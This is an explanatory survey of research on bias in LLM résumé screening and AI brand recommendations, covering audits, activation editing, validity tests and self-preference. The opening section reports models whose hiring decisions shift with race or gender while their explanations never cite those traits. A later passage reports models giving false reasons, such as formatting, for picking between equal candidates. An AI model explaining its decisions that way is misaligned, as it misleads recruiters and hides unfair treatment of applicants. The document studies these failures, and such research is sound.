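A recruiter could catch the mistake if a model wrote that it favoured a candidate because of race. Karvonen and Marks looked for such statements with keyword searches and with GPT-4o as a reviewer, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with longer reasoning enabled, and it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never cited race or gender.

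One résumé described about 20 years of military and government IT work. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude rejected it, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would seem reasonable by itself, and a recruiter normally sees only one.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Its software uses a language model to suggest traits that might affect a decision, then edits the résumés to add or remove each trait. If the decision changes, the software checks whether the tested model's explanation cites the trait. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points, but they cited these traits in no more than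 30% of the decisions that changed. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers although the job did not require Spanish.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks, so their results extend the finding to more models but not to new applicants. Grok discussed race more openly than the other models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related trait in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok mentioned it in 67.5%. In a separate test on university admissions, Grok listed a student's background as a reason to admit them. This openness makes a preference easier to find but does not make the decision fairer. Asking for explanations did not reliably help in Singapore either, where Tan and colleagues found slightly larger average gaps when models had to justify their choices.

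### Editing the model's activations

As a language model reads a résumé, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that varies with race or gender. They used short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, with people from different groups, and then followed four steps at each layer:

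1. Average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model screens candidates, move every activation along u until it reaches b.

The last step changes an activation v into

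v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and ignore the adjustment in the second step. The average is (8, 9) for white names and (2, 1) for Black names. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie 12 and 2 units along this direction, so their midpoint is 7.

Now take one résumé that produces (9, 7) under a white name and (6, 3) under a Black name. These points lie 11 and 6 units along u, so the first must move back by 4 and the second forward by 1:

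(9, 7) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 3.8)

(6, 3) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 3.8)

The two versions are now identical, and the part of the activation at right angles to u, which could hold information about experience or skills, has not changed. In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers, and a name can also change the activation in directions other than u, so a small gap between the two versions may remain.

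Using the midpoint keeps the activations within their normal range. A cruder method moves every activation to zero along u, which would turn (9, 7) into (2.4, −1.8), far from either group's average. In early trials, that method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The next table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged across the four instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

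| Model | Race gap after edit | Gender gap after edit | MMLU before / after | Candidates accepted before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 75.7% / 75.2% | 80% / 79% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.2 | −0.7 | 73.2% / 69.5% | 54% / 67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −1.1 | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83% / 87% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.6 | −2.4 | 79.9% / 79.8% | 40% / 33% |

The edit also reduced the college gaps to about 2 points or less, although Karvonen and Marks had built it from scenarios that never used those colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had treated the colleges as signs of race. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan only halved the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

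Karvonen and Marks say the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. The edit also made this model accept many more candidates. In a test with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, it had accepted 51% of white candidates and 60% of Black candidates under one instruction. After the edit it accepted 80% of both, which was even further from selecting the top tenth. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the edited models still picked the better candidates.

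### Limits of editing a model

Editing a model's activations in this way requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An employer has that access with an open model such as Gemma but not with GPT-4o or Claude, for which it would have to rely on the developer.

The edit also covers only traits that someone has chosen. Karvonen and Marks corrected for the difference between Black and white candidates and between men and women, but not for disability, which aligned models tend to penalise, or for age. Each new trait needs its own examples and tests.

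Details that reveal a candidate's group can also be relevant to the job. Having led a society for women engineers, for example, suggests both gender and leadership experience. *PopResume* (2026) argues that the usual name-swap design breaks the natural links between group and qualifications, so it cannot show which of them affected a score. An edit that removes too much could lower the score of a candidate whose best experience reveals their group.

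More thorough removal can damage useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to change the gender recorded in Llama-2-7B's activations. After simple steering, which adds a fixed direction, a classifier could still recover the original gender 99% of the time. A stronger method cut this to 63%, but it also lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) therefore makes the strength of the correction adjustable, and tests several values to see how much each one reduces accuracy.

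A model whose decisions show no gap between groups may still hold information that could produce one. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested mortgage applications with Black- and white-sounding names and found equal approval rates. But they could reverse nearly all of some models' decisions by taking the average internal difference between the groups, multiplying it by as much as 40, and adding it back. This shows what the information could do if amplified, not what happens in ordinary use.

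*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) used the same hiring task as Karvonen and Marks on three smaller open models. It found that the models' internal measures of a candidate's competence could differ by group even when hiring rates did not. Raising or lowering the competence measure changed how many candidates the models accepted. Neither study tested the fix proposed by Karvonen and Marks, but both suggest that auditing decisions alone can miss a bias that a new prompt might bring out.

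### Reordering the list or retraining the model

An employer that cannot edit the model can reorder the model's ranking until each group reaches a target share. This works with any ranker and guarantees the target shares if enough candidates are available. But it requires the employer to know each candidate's group and use it in the decision, which is legally risky in the United States. A target for Black candidates overall could also leave a penalty for Black men in place if Black women filled most of the extra places.

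*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) corrects for gender bias inside a small search ranker. The ranker represents each word as several components. Halving the weight of the two components most sensitive to gender reduced the imbalance between male and female words in the top ten results by about 17%, but lowered ranking quality by 2% to 3%. The experiments ranked text passages rather than people, so it is unclear how well the method would work on résumés.

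Retraining the model could make a fix last, although it made the article ranker Wang and colleagues tested less consistent. In tests on tables of data, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that in 72% of comparisons, retraining gave fairer results than putting examples in the prompt. The results also depend on the training examples, and past hiring decisions are a risky source. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained on biased decisions is more likely to copy the bias when its inputs reveal group membership, as résumés often do.

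Retraining can also create a bias in a model that previously seemed fair. Tripathy and Buckmann did this deliberately by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer of a model with about 12 billion. An employer that customises a ranker therefore cannot rely on an audit of the original model.

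## Whether the model picks the better-qualified candidate

A ranker can treat every group equally and still be bad at choosing people. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for a job, ten of each are qualified, and the employer interviews ten people. A ranker that chose at random would pick five women and five men on average, and it would pass a name-swap audit because names wouldn't affect its choices. But only about two of the ten interviewees would be qualified. Each qualified applicant would have a 10% chance of an interview, compared with 50% under a perfect ranker.

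A ranker that counted keywords would also pass the audit. Both lack validity. A ranker is valid if job-relevant qualifications determine its choice and irrelevant details do not. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats validity and fairness as separate properties, since a model can have either without the other. For example, a model might reliably pick the stronger candidate but favour men whenever two candidates are equal, or it might treat men and women alike because it cannot tell good applicants from bad ones.

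### A model that gave almost everyone 92

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found an example of the second kind among 13 free versions of eight chat services. The fast version of Grok gave the same score, 92 out of 100, to three résumés without names: one from a strong applicant for a finance job, one from a good applicant for an HR job and one from a weak applicant for a senior job in fraud prevention. Adding names did not change the first two scores and lowered the third by about 3 points. Grok was one of the least biased models by the standard of a name-swap audit.

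Webster then submitted each résumé for the other two jobs. For the HR job, Grok gave the HR manager 92, the fraud applicant 92 and the finance manager 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster calls Grok's result an "illusion of neutrality" because names made little difference to Grok's scores, but Grok hardly distinguished between applicants at all.

The last test used two résumés from people who had worked as waiters and baristas and wanted to become finance directors. One was full of financial jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the résumé with jargon 92 and the other 15. The slow version of Mistral's Le Chat gave them about 90 and 10, while the fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both 10.

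Grok gave the plain résumé a score of 15, which shows that it could reject an obviously unsuitable applicant. The study is also small. It used three main résumés, which Webster sorted into quality levels with the help of ChatGPT-4o, and tested models from mid-2025. Apparent neutrality can be real. ChatGPT's fast version gave men and women almost identical scores and also distinguished best between suitable and unsuitable applicants.

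### Résumé pairs with a known order

To measure validity properly, researchers need pairs of résumés for which they know the right answer. Past hiring decisions and recruiters' ratings are poor answer keys because they may be biased or simply wrong. Castleman and colleagues instead constructed pairs in which one candidate has everything the other has and more. If R(a) and R(b) are the sets of job-relevant qualifications of two candidates, a valid ranker follows two rules:

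- if R(a) contains all of R(b) and something extra, choose a
- if R(a) = R(b), choose neither

The researchers collected 186 job postings, mostly from technology companies, and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote basic résumés with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers created weaker candidates by removing one to three of these qualifications, and stronger candidates by adding one to three preferred ones. For equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added signals of race and gender. Including some extra jobs such as nursing, the dataset had 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones.

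Nine models compared the candidates and could decline to choose. The first two columns of results show how often each model picked the stronger candidate, averaged over the two models that wrote the résumés. The last two show how often each model correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates.

| Model | Stronger picked, 1 qualification apart | Stronger picked, 3 apart | Equals left tied, software engineers | Equals left tied, nurse practitioners |
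|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 37% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

A model that always declined to choose would score 0% in the first two columns and 100% in the last two, so the two halves of the table have to be read together. Llama 3.3 70B almost always declines to choose when the candidates are one qualification apart. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always picks someone, even when it has no reason to. Only the first three models did well on both kinds of pair.

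Most errors on unequal pairs were unnecessary ties. These made up 93% of the typical model's errors, and it rarely picked the weaker candidate. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Castleman and colleagues argue that an unnecessary tie does less harm than a wrong choice because a person can review it. But this depends on whether the employer has someone review ties. If the software breaks them by the order in which people applied, the better candidate can still lose, and nobody will notice.

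Some of the errors are also debatable. One pair differed only in a phrase about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models called it a tie. In another, one candidate listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. But the posting had asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which both candidates may have had. Roy and colleagues built pairs by the same method for jobs in India and asked 15 specialists to check whether the intended candidate was better qualified. The specialists agreed in only about 80% of their judgements, even though the forms highlighted the changes. So a model that picks the intended candidate 87% of the time isn't necessarily a worse judge than a person.

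Other results suggest that the table overstates the models' accuracy. When the test used real software engineers' résumés from Reddit, edited in the same way, the models picked the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. GPT-5 fell from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. Rewording the prompt by hand cut Gemma's rate from 96% to 69%. The test also covers only the easiest comparisons. Two real finalists usually each have something the other lacks, so there may be no right answer to check against.

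### What models do with equal candidates

When a model picked one of two equal candidates, it sometimes gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the formats were alike. Names had little effect on these unjustified choices. When names were the only signal of a candidate's group, models wrongly picked white men in 10% of equal pairs and the other three groups in 11% to 12%. When a résumé stated the group outright, for example through an award from an association of Black or women professionals, the rates rose to 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the others.

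In a version of the test that did not allow ties, the models again chose white men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed one even though it was the best at recognising qualifications.

The paper's appendix reports that white software engineers did better than Black ones when ties were possible. This is probably a copying error, because the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures for all nine models.

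### Missing qualifications and caste in India

How competent a model looks can also depend on whether it gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. Roy and colleagues had their four models judge 210 résumés one at a time, for 14 jobs in technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé lowered every model's score out of 100 for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no shortlisting was much less sensitive to the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the weakened résumé less often for 12 jobs and GPT-OSS-120B for 11, but MiniMax-M3 did so for only five and Nemotron-3-Ultra for two.

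For one software job, weakening the résumé lowered MiniMax's average score for it from 72 to 59.5, but MiniMax still shortlisted it every time. Its yes-or-no answers matched a cutoff of about 53, while DeepSeek's matched one of 73. An employer that sets one pass mark for all models would get very different shortlists. Asking about each qualification separately did not solve the problem either, because MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing requirements, compared with 87% for DeepSeek.

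Nemotron was the model whose scores differed between ethnic and gender groups, but its yes-or-no answers hardly changed even when qualifications were missing. A bias audit that used only those answers might have missed the group differences.

Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias using surnames from India's 2011 caste census. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with others. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the largest individual gaps were wide. DeepSeek scored a weakened version of an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé 30 under the name "Rahul Damor", from the protected group, and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". The full version scored 72 under both names. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards from a large set of scores, so these cases are not evidence of a general caste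 bias.

When Roy and colleagues asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8% to 11% of the surnames were associated with the protected castes and tribes, which make up about 29% of the population. This underrepresentation matters for training materials or job adverts with invented employees, but the average scores did not show the same bias. The researchers did not test regional bias. They cite one experiment in which varying names by region, caste and gender made no significant difference to ratings of Indian interviews, and another study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

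### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same models that employers use to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives them an advantage. The study used 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer, written by people in 24 fields before AI writing tools became common. Seven models each received the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same résumé, without seeing the rest of it.

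Self-preference is the share of pairs in which a model picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other text. The researchers used a regression to adjust for differences in writing quality. It gives each model a coefficient β, which converts to a gap:

self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives a gap of 0.82, or 82 percentage points. The paper reports this as 82%, but GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Six of the seven models had gaps between 67 and 82 points, and Mistral 7B's was 28.

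The table also shows results from a second experiment, in which the models only polished the human summaries, and from two attempts to reduce the bias. The figures for polished summaries come from applying the formula above to the paper's coefficients.

| Model | New summary | Polished summary | New summary, with instruction | New summary, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 | 61 | 30 |
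| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 | 60 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 | not tested | not tested |

### Was quality really equal?

The regression adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. These features are poor measures of how much an employer can learn from a summary. In one example from the paper, the applicant's own summary mentions customer service and an analytical mind. GPT-4o's version adds a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that must choose the stronger candidate from these summaries alone has a good reason to prefer GPT-4o's version. The 67 to 82 points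 therefore probably include a reasonable preference for more information.

Xu, Li and Jiang also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. Three models tended to choose their own text even when people preferred the human version. This is a better control because it does not depend on counting words, but each person judged only 30 pairs, and the judges were online workers rather than recruiters.

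The polishing experiment is the most convincing. Each model had instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and improve only the wording. The gap shrank for all seven models, including from 82 points to 49 for GPT-4o, but it was still at least 47 points for six of them. A large preference therefore remains when the facts are the same, although some of it may be a preference for clearer prose.

It is less clear that the models prefer their own writing in particular. A model that favoured any AI-written text would produce the same results against human summaries. When models compared their new summaries with those of another model, DeepSeek favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, Llama had no clear preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a shared preference for the way AI models write.

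### How much it could affect a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers took five candidates at a time and gave the screening model two summaries of each, one written by a person and one by the model itself. The model had to shortlist four of the ten summaries. Without bias, it would pick two of each kind on average. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

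The paper does not make clear what these percentages measure. If they are ratios of selection rates, AI-written summaries filled between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a gap in percentage points, and in that case a figure of 60% would mean that AI-written summaries filled more than three of the four places. The simulation also used the new summaries, which could contain extra information, and assumed that half the applicants used exactly the same model as the employer.

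### Two remedies

Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé and to judge only its content reduced Llama's gap from 79 points to 30, but had much less effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

The other is a vote between the original model and two very small Llama models that have little or no self-preference. This cut the gap to between 23 and 30 points for all three models tested. But adding poor judges could produce much the same result. If the two small models guessed at random, the large model's choice would win three times out of four, which would cut any gap in half. GPT-4o's gap would fall from 82 to 41 points even though its bias had not changed. The smallest model's choices had almost no relation to the text features in the regression, so it may have been close to guessing. The vote could also halve the large model's ability to pick the better candidate, which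 Xu, Li and Jiang did not test.

### Who loses, and why ordinary audits miss it

People who write their own résumés lose most. Some can't afford a good AI tool, don't know how to use one, or apply in a language that AI handles badly, while others choose not to use one. Applicants who use a different model from the employer's may also lose a little, though the evidence is weaker. The advantage of AI-written résumés gives every applicant a reason to use AI, just as sellers have a reason to rewrite product listings for AI buyers. If more applicants do, résumés may become more alike. Employers could then find it harder to tell applicants apart and may overlook good ones with plain summaries.

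A name-swap audit cannot detect a preference for résumés written with the employer's model, because it puts different names on the same text. An impact ratio by race or sex can also miss it. Suppose half the women and half the men use that model to write their résumés, and the ranker advances 40% of the applicants who used it and 20% of the rest. It advances 30% of each sex, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though people who wrote their own résumés were half as likely to advance. If one group used AI less, the ratio would fall, but an auditor might attribute the drop to the applicants' names or qualifications. To find the cause, an audit has to compare human and AI versions of the same résumé.

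Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were not consistently better at ranking résumés they had written themselves. This does not contradict the evidence of self-preference, because the same model wrote both résumés in each pair and neither candidate could gain from self-preference.

### Do purpose-built hiring models do better?

Employers could buy software designed for hiring instead of using a general chat model. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, report that one such product, Match Score, is more accurate and fairer than nine language models. All four authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

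The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with the candidates' names hidden. A candidate counted as successful if an employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate would score higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Match Score reached 0.85, and the language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, reached 0.74 to 0.77.

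The researchers measured fairness by splitting each model's scores at the median and comparing how often each group reached it. Match Score's lowest impact ratio by race was 0.96, against 0.64 to 0.81 for the language models. When they combined race and gender, every language model's lowest ratio was below 0.8, while Match Score's was 0.91. GPT-4o did better than Match Score on gender alone, with a ratio of almost exactly 1.

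The accuracy result is unsurprising, because Anzenberg and colleagues had trained Match Score on hiring data and gave the language models no examples. It also shows only that Match Score predicts employers' decisions, which may be biased or mistaken. Some of those employers may have seen Match Score's ratings before deciding, which would make it look more accurate than it is. At the median cutoff, Match Score's F1 score, which balances wrongly selected candidates against missed ones, was only slightly higher than GPT-4.1's (0.753 versus 0.749).

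The fairness result is also hard to interpret because these were real applicants, and the groups may have differed in qualifications. A low ratio therefore does not prove that a model was biased. GPT-4o's lowest ratio by race, 0.77, comes from comparing Native American applicants with Asian ones. Its selection rates for Black and white applicants were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. The results make it plausible that training on hiring data helps, but a fairer test would give the language models the same training and have someone other than the vendor compare all the models on résumés whose correct order is known.

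## Which countries' brands AI assistants recommend

In March 2025, researchers sent three AI models more than 2,000 open-ended requests in English for recommendations, such as a good hotel chain or running shoe. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash named American brands several times as often as European or Asian ones in most categories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 often did too. This may be partly because the models treated anyone writing in English as living in the United States. Brand fame also had an effect in later experiments, where models always chose a famous brand over invented ones when the products were otherwise identical, but usually stopped choosing it when a rival was clearly better.

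### How the audit counted recommendations

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ChoiceEval, which starts from nine types of user, such as people on a budget, environmentally conscious people and people who want the newest technology. GPT-4o adapted each type to ten topics and wrote 23 questions for each combination, for a total of 207 questions per topic and 2,070 overall. The researchers checked the questions and asked each one in a new chat from Sweden. GPT-4o then read each answer five times and chose five recommendations by majority vote. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", and found no mistakes in a sample of 15 questions per topic.

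In eight of the topics, each recommendation had a definite home, such as a company's headquarters, which the researchers classed as American, European or Asian. For one model, one topic and one type of user, the measure of geographic preference is

preference = ln((American recommendations + 0.5) / (European recommendations + 0.5))

with a second version for Asia. Zero means equal numbers, and a positive value means more American recommendations. The added 0.5 avoids division by zero.

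For electric cars, the 23 questions for one type of user can produce up to 115 recommendations. If 60 were for American cars and 20 for European ones, the preference would be ln(60.5 / 20.5), or 1.08. Raising e to that power gives the ratio, about three American cars for every European one. The researchers averaged the preference over the nine types of user. Gemini's actual average for electric cars was 0.89, a ratio of 2.4.

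This measure gives fifth place as much weight as first, unlike the exposure formula. The researchers also left out any brand that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers.

### Results by topic

The table converts the published averages into ratios. A value of 3 means that American names appeared three times as often.

| Topic | US / Europe: Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek | US / Asia: Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
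|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 11.7 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Laptops | 80 | 143 | 56 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Phone and internet providers | 21 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 36 | 140 | 23 |
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 42 | 143 | 140 |
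| Weekend getaway cities | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |

Each model named certain brands for almost any kind of user. Tesla appeared in about 90% of all three models' answers about electric cars. Marriott was the most common hotel chain, appearing in 77% of GPT's answers, 64% of Gemini's and 43% of DeepSeek's. For running shoes, GPT and DeepSeek most often named Nike, and Gemini named Brooks. These brands are all American, but the most common smartphone brand was South Korea's Samsung, which appeared in at least 91% of each model's answers.

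The largest ratios are the least informative. GPT's 143 for laptops is roughly what the formula gives for 71 American recommendations and no European ones, since 71.5 / 0.5 = 143. One European recommendation would have cut it to 48. Europe also has few well-known laptop makers, so even a fair assistant would recommend few European laptops. The paper says the American models' ratios approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in every comparison, but the ratios it reports for electric cars are between 2.4 and 4.3.

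Rienecker and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek leaned less towards the United States. It had the lowest ratio in nine of the 16 comparisons, and it recommended European cities for weekend trips more than twice as often as American ones. But it favoured American running shoes over Asian ones, and American universities over European ones, more than either American model did, which a bias towards the developer's home country can't explain.

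American brands led on average across the nine types of user. For GPT and Gemini, the lead over Europe was statistically significant in all eight topics. But Gemini's result for electric cars has a p-value of 0.022, which implies that the lead varied widely between types of user. If the nine values follow a bell curve, one or two types of user probably got at least as many European cars as American ones.

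### Did the models assume an American customer?

The models most often recommended Verizon and T-Mobile for phone and internet service, but neither serves ordinary customers in Sweden. For weekend getaways, Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were all American cities, led by Asheville, North Carolina, and GPT's were nine American cities and Barcelona. Someone in Sweden would find these answers nearly useless, though they would suit someone in the United States. The models may have favoured American names mainly because they answered as if the user lived there.

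Rienecker and colleagues asked only in English, so their audit cannot test this. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, tested the effects of language and location separately. In August 2026 he asked ChatGPT about accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in four countries and repeating each question six times. When he asked in Norwegian from Oslo, ChatGPT named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta every time and no international ones. When he asked the same question in English from Oslo, it named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time, and Fiken only once. When he asked in English from Estonia and Turkey, it named no local products.

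Location also affected the recommendations. A question asked in Turkish from Berlin got an answer in Turkish that mostly recommended German software. Unlike the other languages, English seems to have prompted international recommendations rather than specifically American ones, since FreshBooks and Wave are Canadian.

When Żatuchin asked about project-management software, however, the answers named ClickUp and Asana in every language and never a domestic product, although Germany has several. He suggests accounting software is different because it has to follow national tax rules. The samples are small, and he runs a company that sells measurements of how often AI systems mention a brand.

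*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), a larger study by the same author, covered 66 brands in 12 languages with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity Sonar Pro. Asking in a brand's home language instead of English raised the share of answers that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and by 15 for multinationals. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the local brands must have averaged 20% or less in English.

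English-language training data could also explain why a Chinese model favours America. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found a similar pattern in surveys about values. Both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference.

### Market share, fame and quality

American brands could also come up more often because they sell more or are better. Rienecker and colleagues checked some topics against outside lists. The world's ten largest footwear companies include four American, three European and three Asian ones, so a list in those proportions would have 1.3 American brands for every European one. GPT's ratio was 4.4, 3.3 times as high. The comparison is rough because the list covers all footwear, and Nike is much larger than most of the others. The top ten universities in the QS world ranking are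 five European, four American and one Asian, so it is harder to defend naming American universities 9 to 13 times as often as European ones.

Other comparisons are weaker. The researchers compared the suggestions for weekend trips with the cities that international travellers visit most, but few people choose a weekend trip that way. They also note that China's BYD sells more electric cars than any other company. BYD was not selling passenger cars in the United States at the time of the audit, so it was reasonable to leave it out for an American buyer, though a mistake to do so for a Swedish one.

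In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for what predicts whether a model recommends a brand. They listed the main competitors in five product categories, mostly from market data, so they could see which brands the models left out. Then they asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands, 40 times per category.

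Many established brands never appeared in the recommendations, including European ones such as Philips and Braun for coffee makers and American ones such as L.L.Bean for hiking jackets and Craftsman for cordless drills. A survey measure of how readily people think of a brand had little connection with its rank. The best predictor of rank was how often people searched for the brand on Google, though this does not show that searches cause recommendations.

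Short lists can also exaggerate small differences between brands. All 240 lists of cordless drills contained the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. A model that ranked brands strictly by sales or quality would also name the same five every time, leaving out the sixth even if it was almost as good. One country's brands can therefore appear far more often than another's without the model preferring either country. A brand's nationality can also be unclear, since Milwaukee is an American brand with a Hong Kong owner.

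### Famous brands against invented ones

Real brands differ in quality, price and reputation. To isolate the effect of the name, Chu and Hou (2026) made lists of ten skincare products for *Incumbent Advantage*, with one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Random choice would have produced about 67 such recommendations. The models also always chose Anker among USB cables and Duracell among batteries.

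Real brands' advantage mostly disappeared when the products differed. In a choice between two products, the real brand won only 3% of the time against an invented brand with clearly better specifications. Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars in the customer rating would be enough for the invented brand to win half the time.

The models differed widely around that average. When the invented brand had the smallest rating lead tested, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of trials, Gemini in 83%, and Claude in 22%. Larger rating leads alone raised Claude's figure to only about 42%.

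In a further experiment with 14,395 trials, the models ranked all ten products. Specifications accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the products differed, and the researchers made them range from clearly good to clearly bad. Among products of medium quality, the real brand's average rank was 1.5 and an invented brand's was 5.6. Brand can therefore matter a great deal when shoppers choose between similar products, as they often do.

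Choosing the familiar brand in a tie can be reasonable, because it has a track record and an unknown brand may be riskier. Many human buyers would reason the same way. An invented brand is an extreme case, since a real newcomer would have at least a website and some press. But if every assistant breaks every tie in favor of the familiar brand, a newcomer with an equally good product gets no sales from ties.

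### Earlier evidence on local brands and poorer countries

Researchers had found signs of these patterns in older models. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to fill in a missing word in sentences about brands. The models tended to choose positive words for global brands and negative words for local ones. In GPT-4o, this tendency was stronger when the sentence said only "global brand" or "local brand" without naming one, so a lack of information about particular companies cannot be the whole cause.

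The models also recommended luxury gifts more often for people in richer countries. When asked to choose gifts for two friends, GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand 99% of the time for the friend in a rich country and 2% of the time for the friend in a poor one, although the giver was paying for both.

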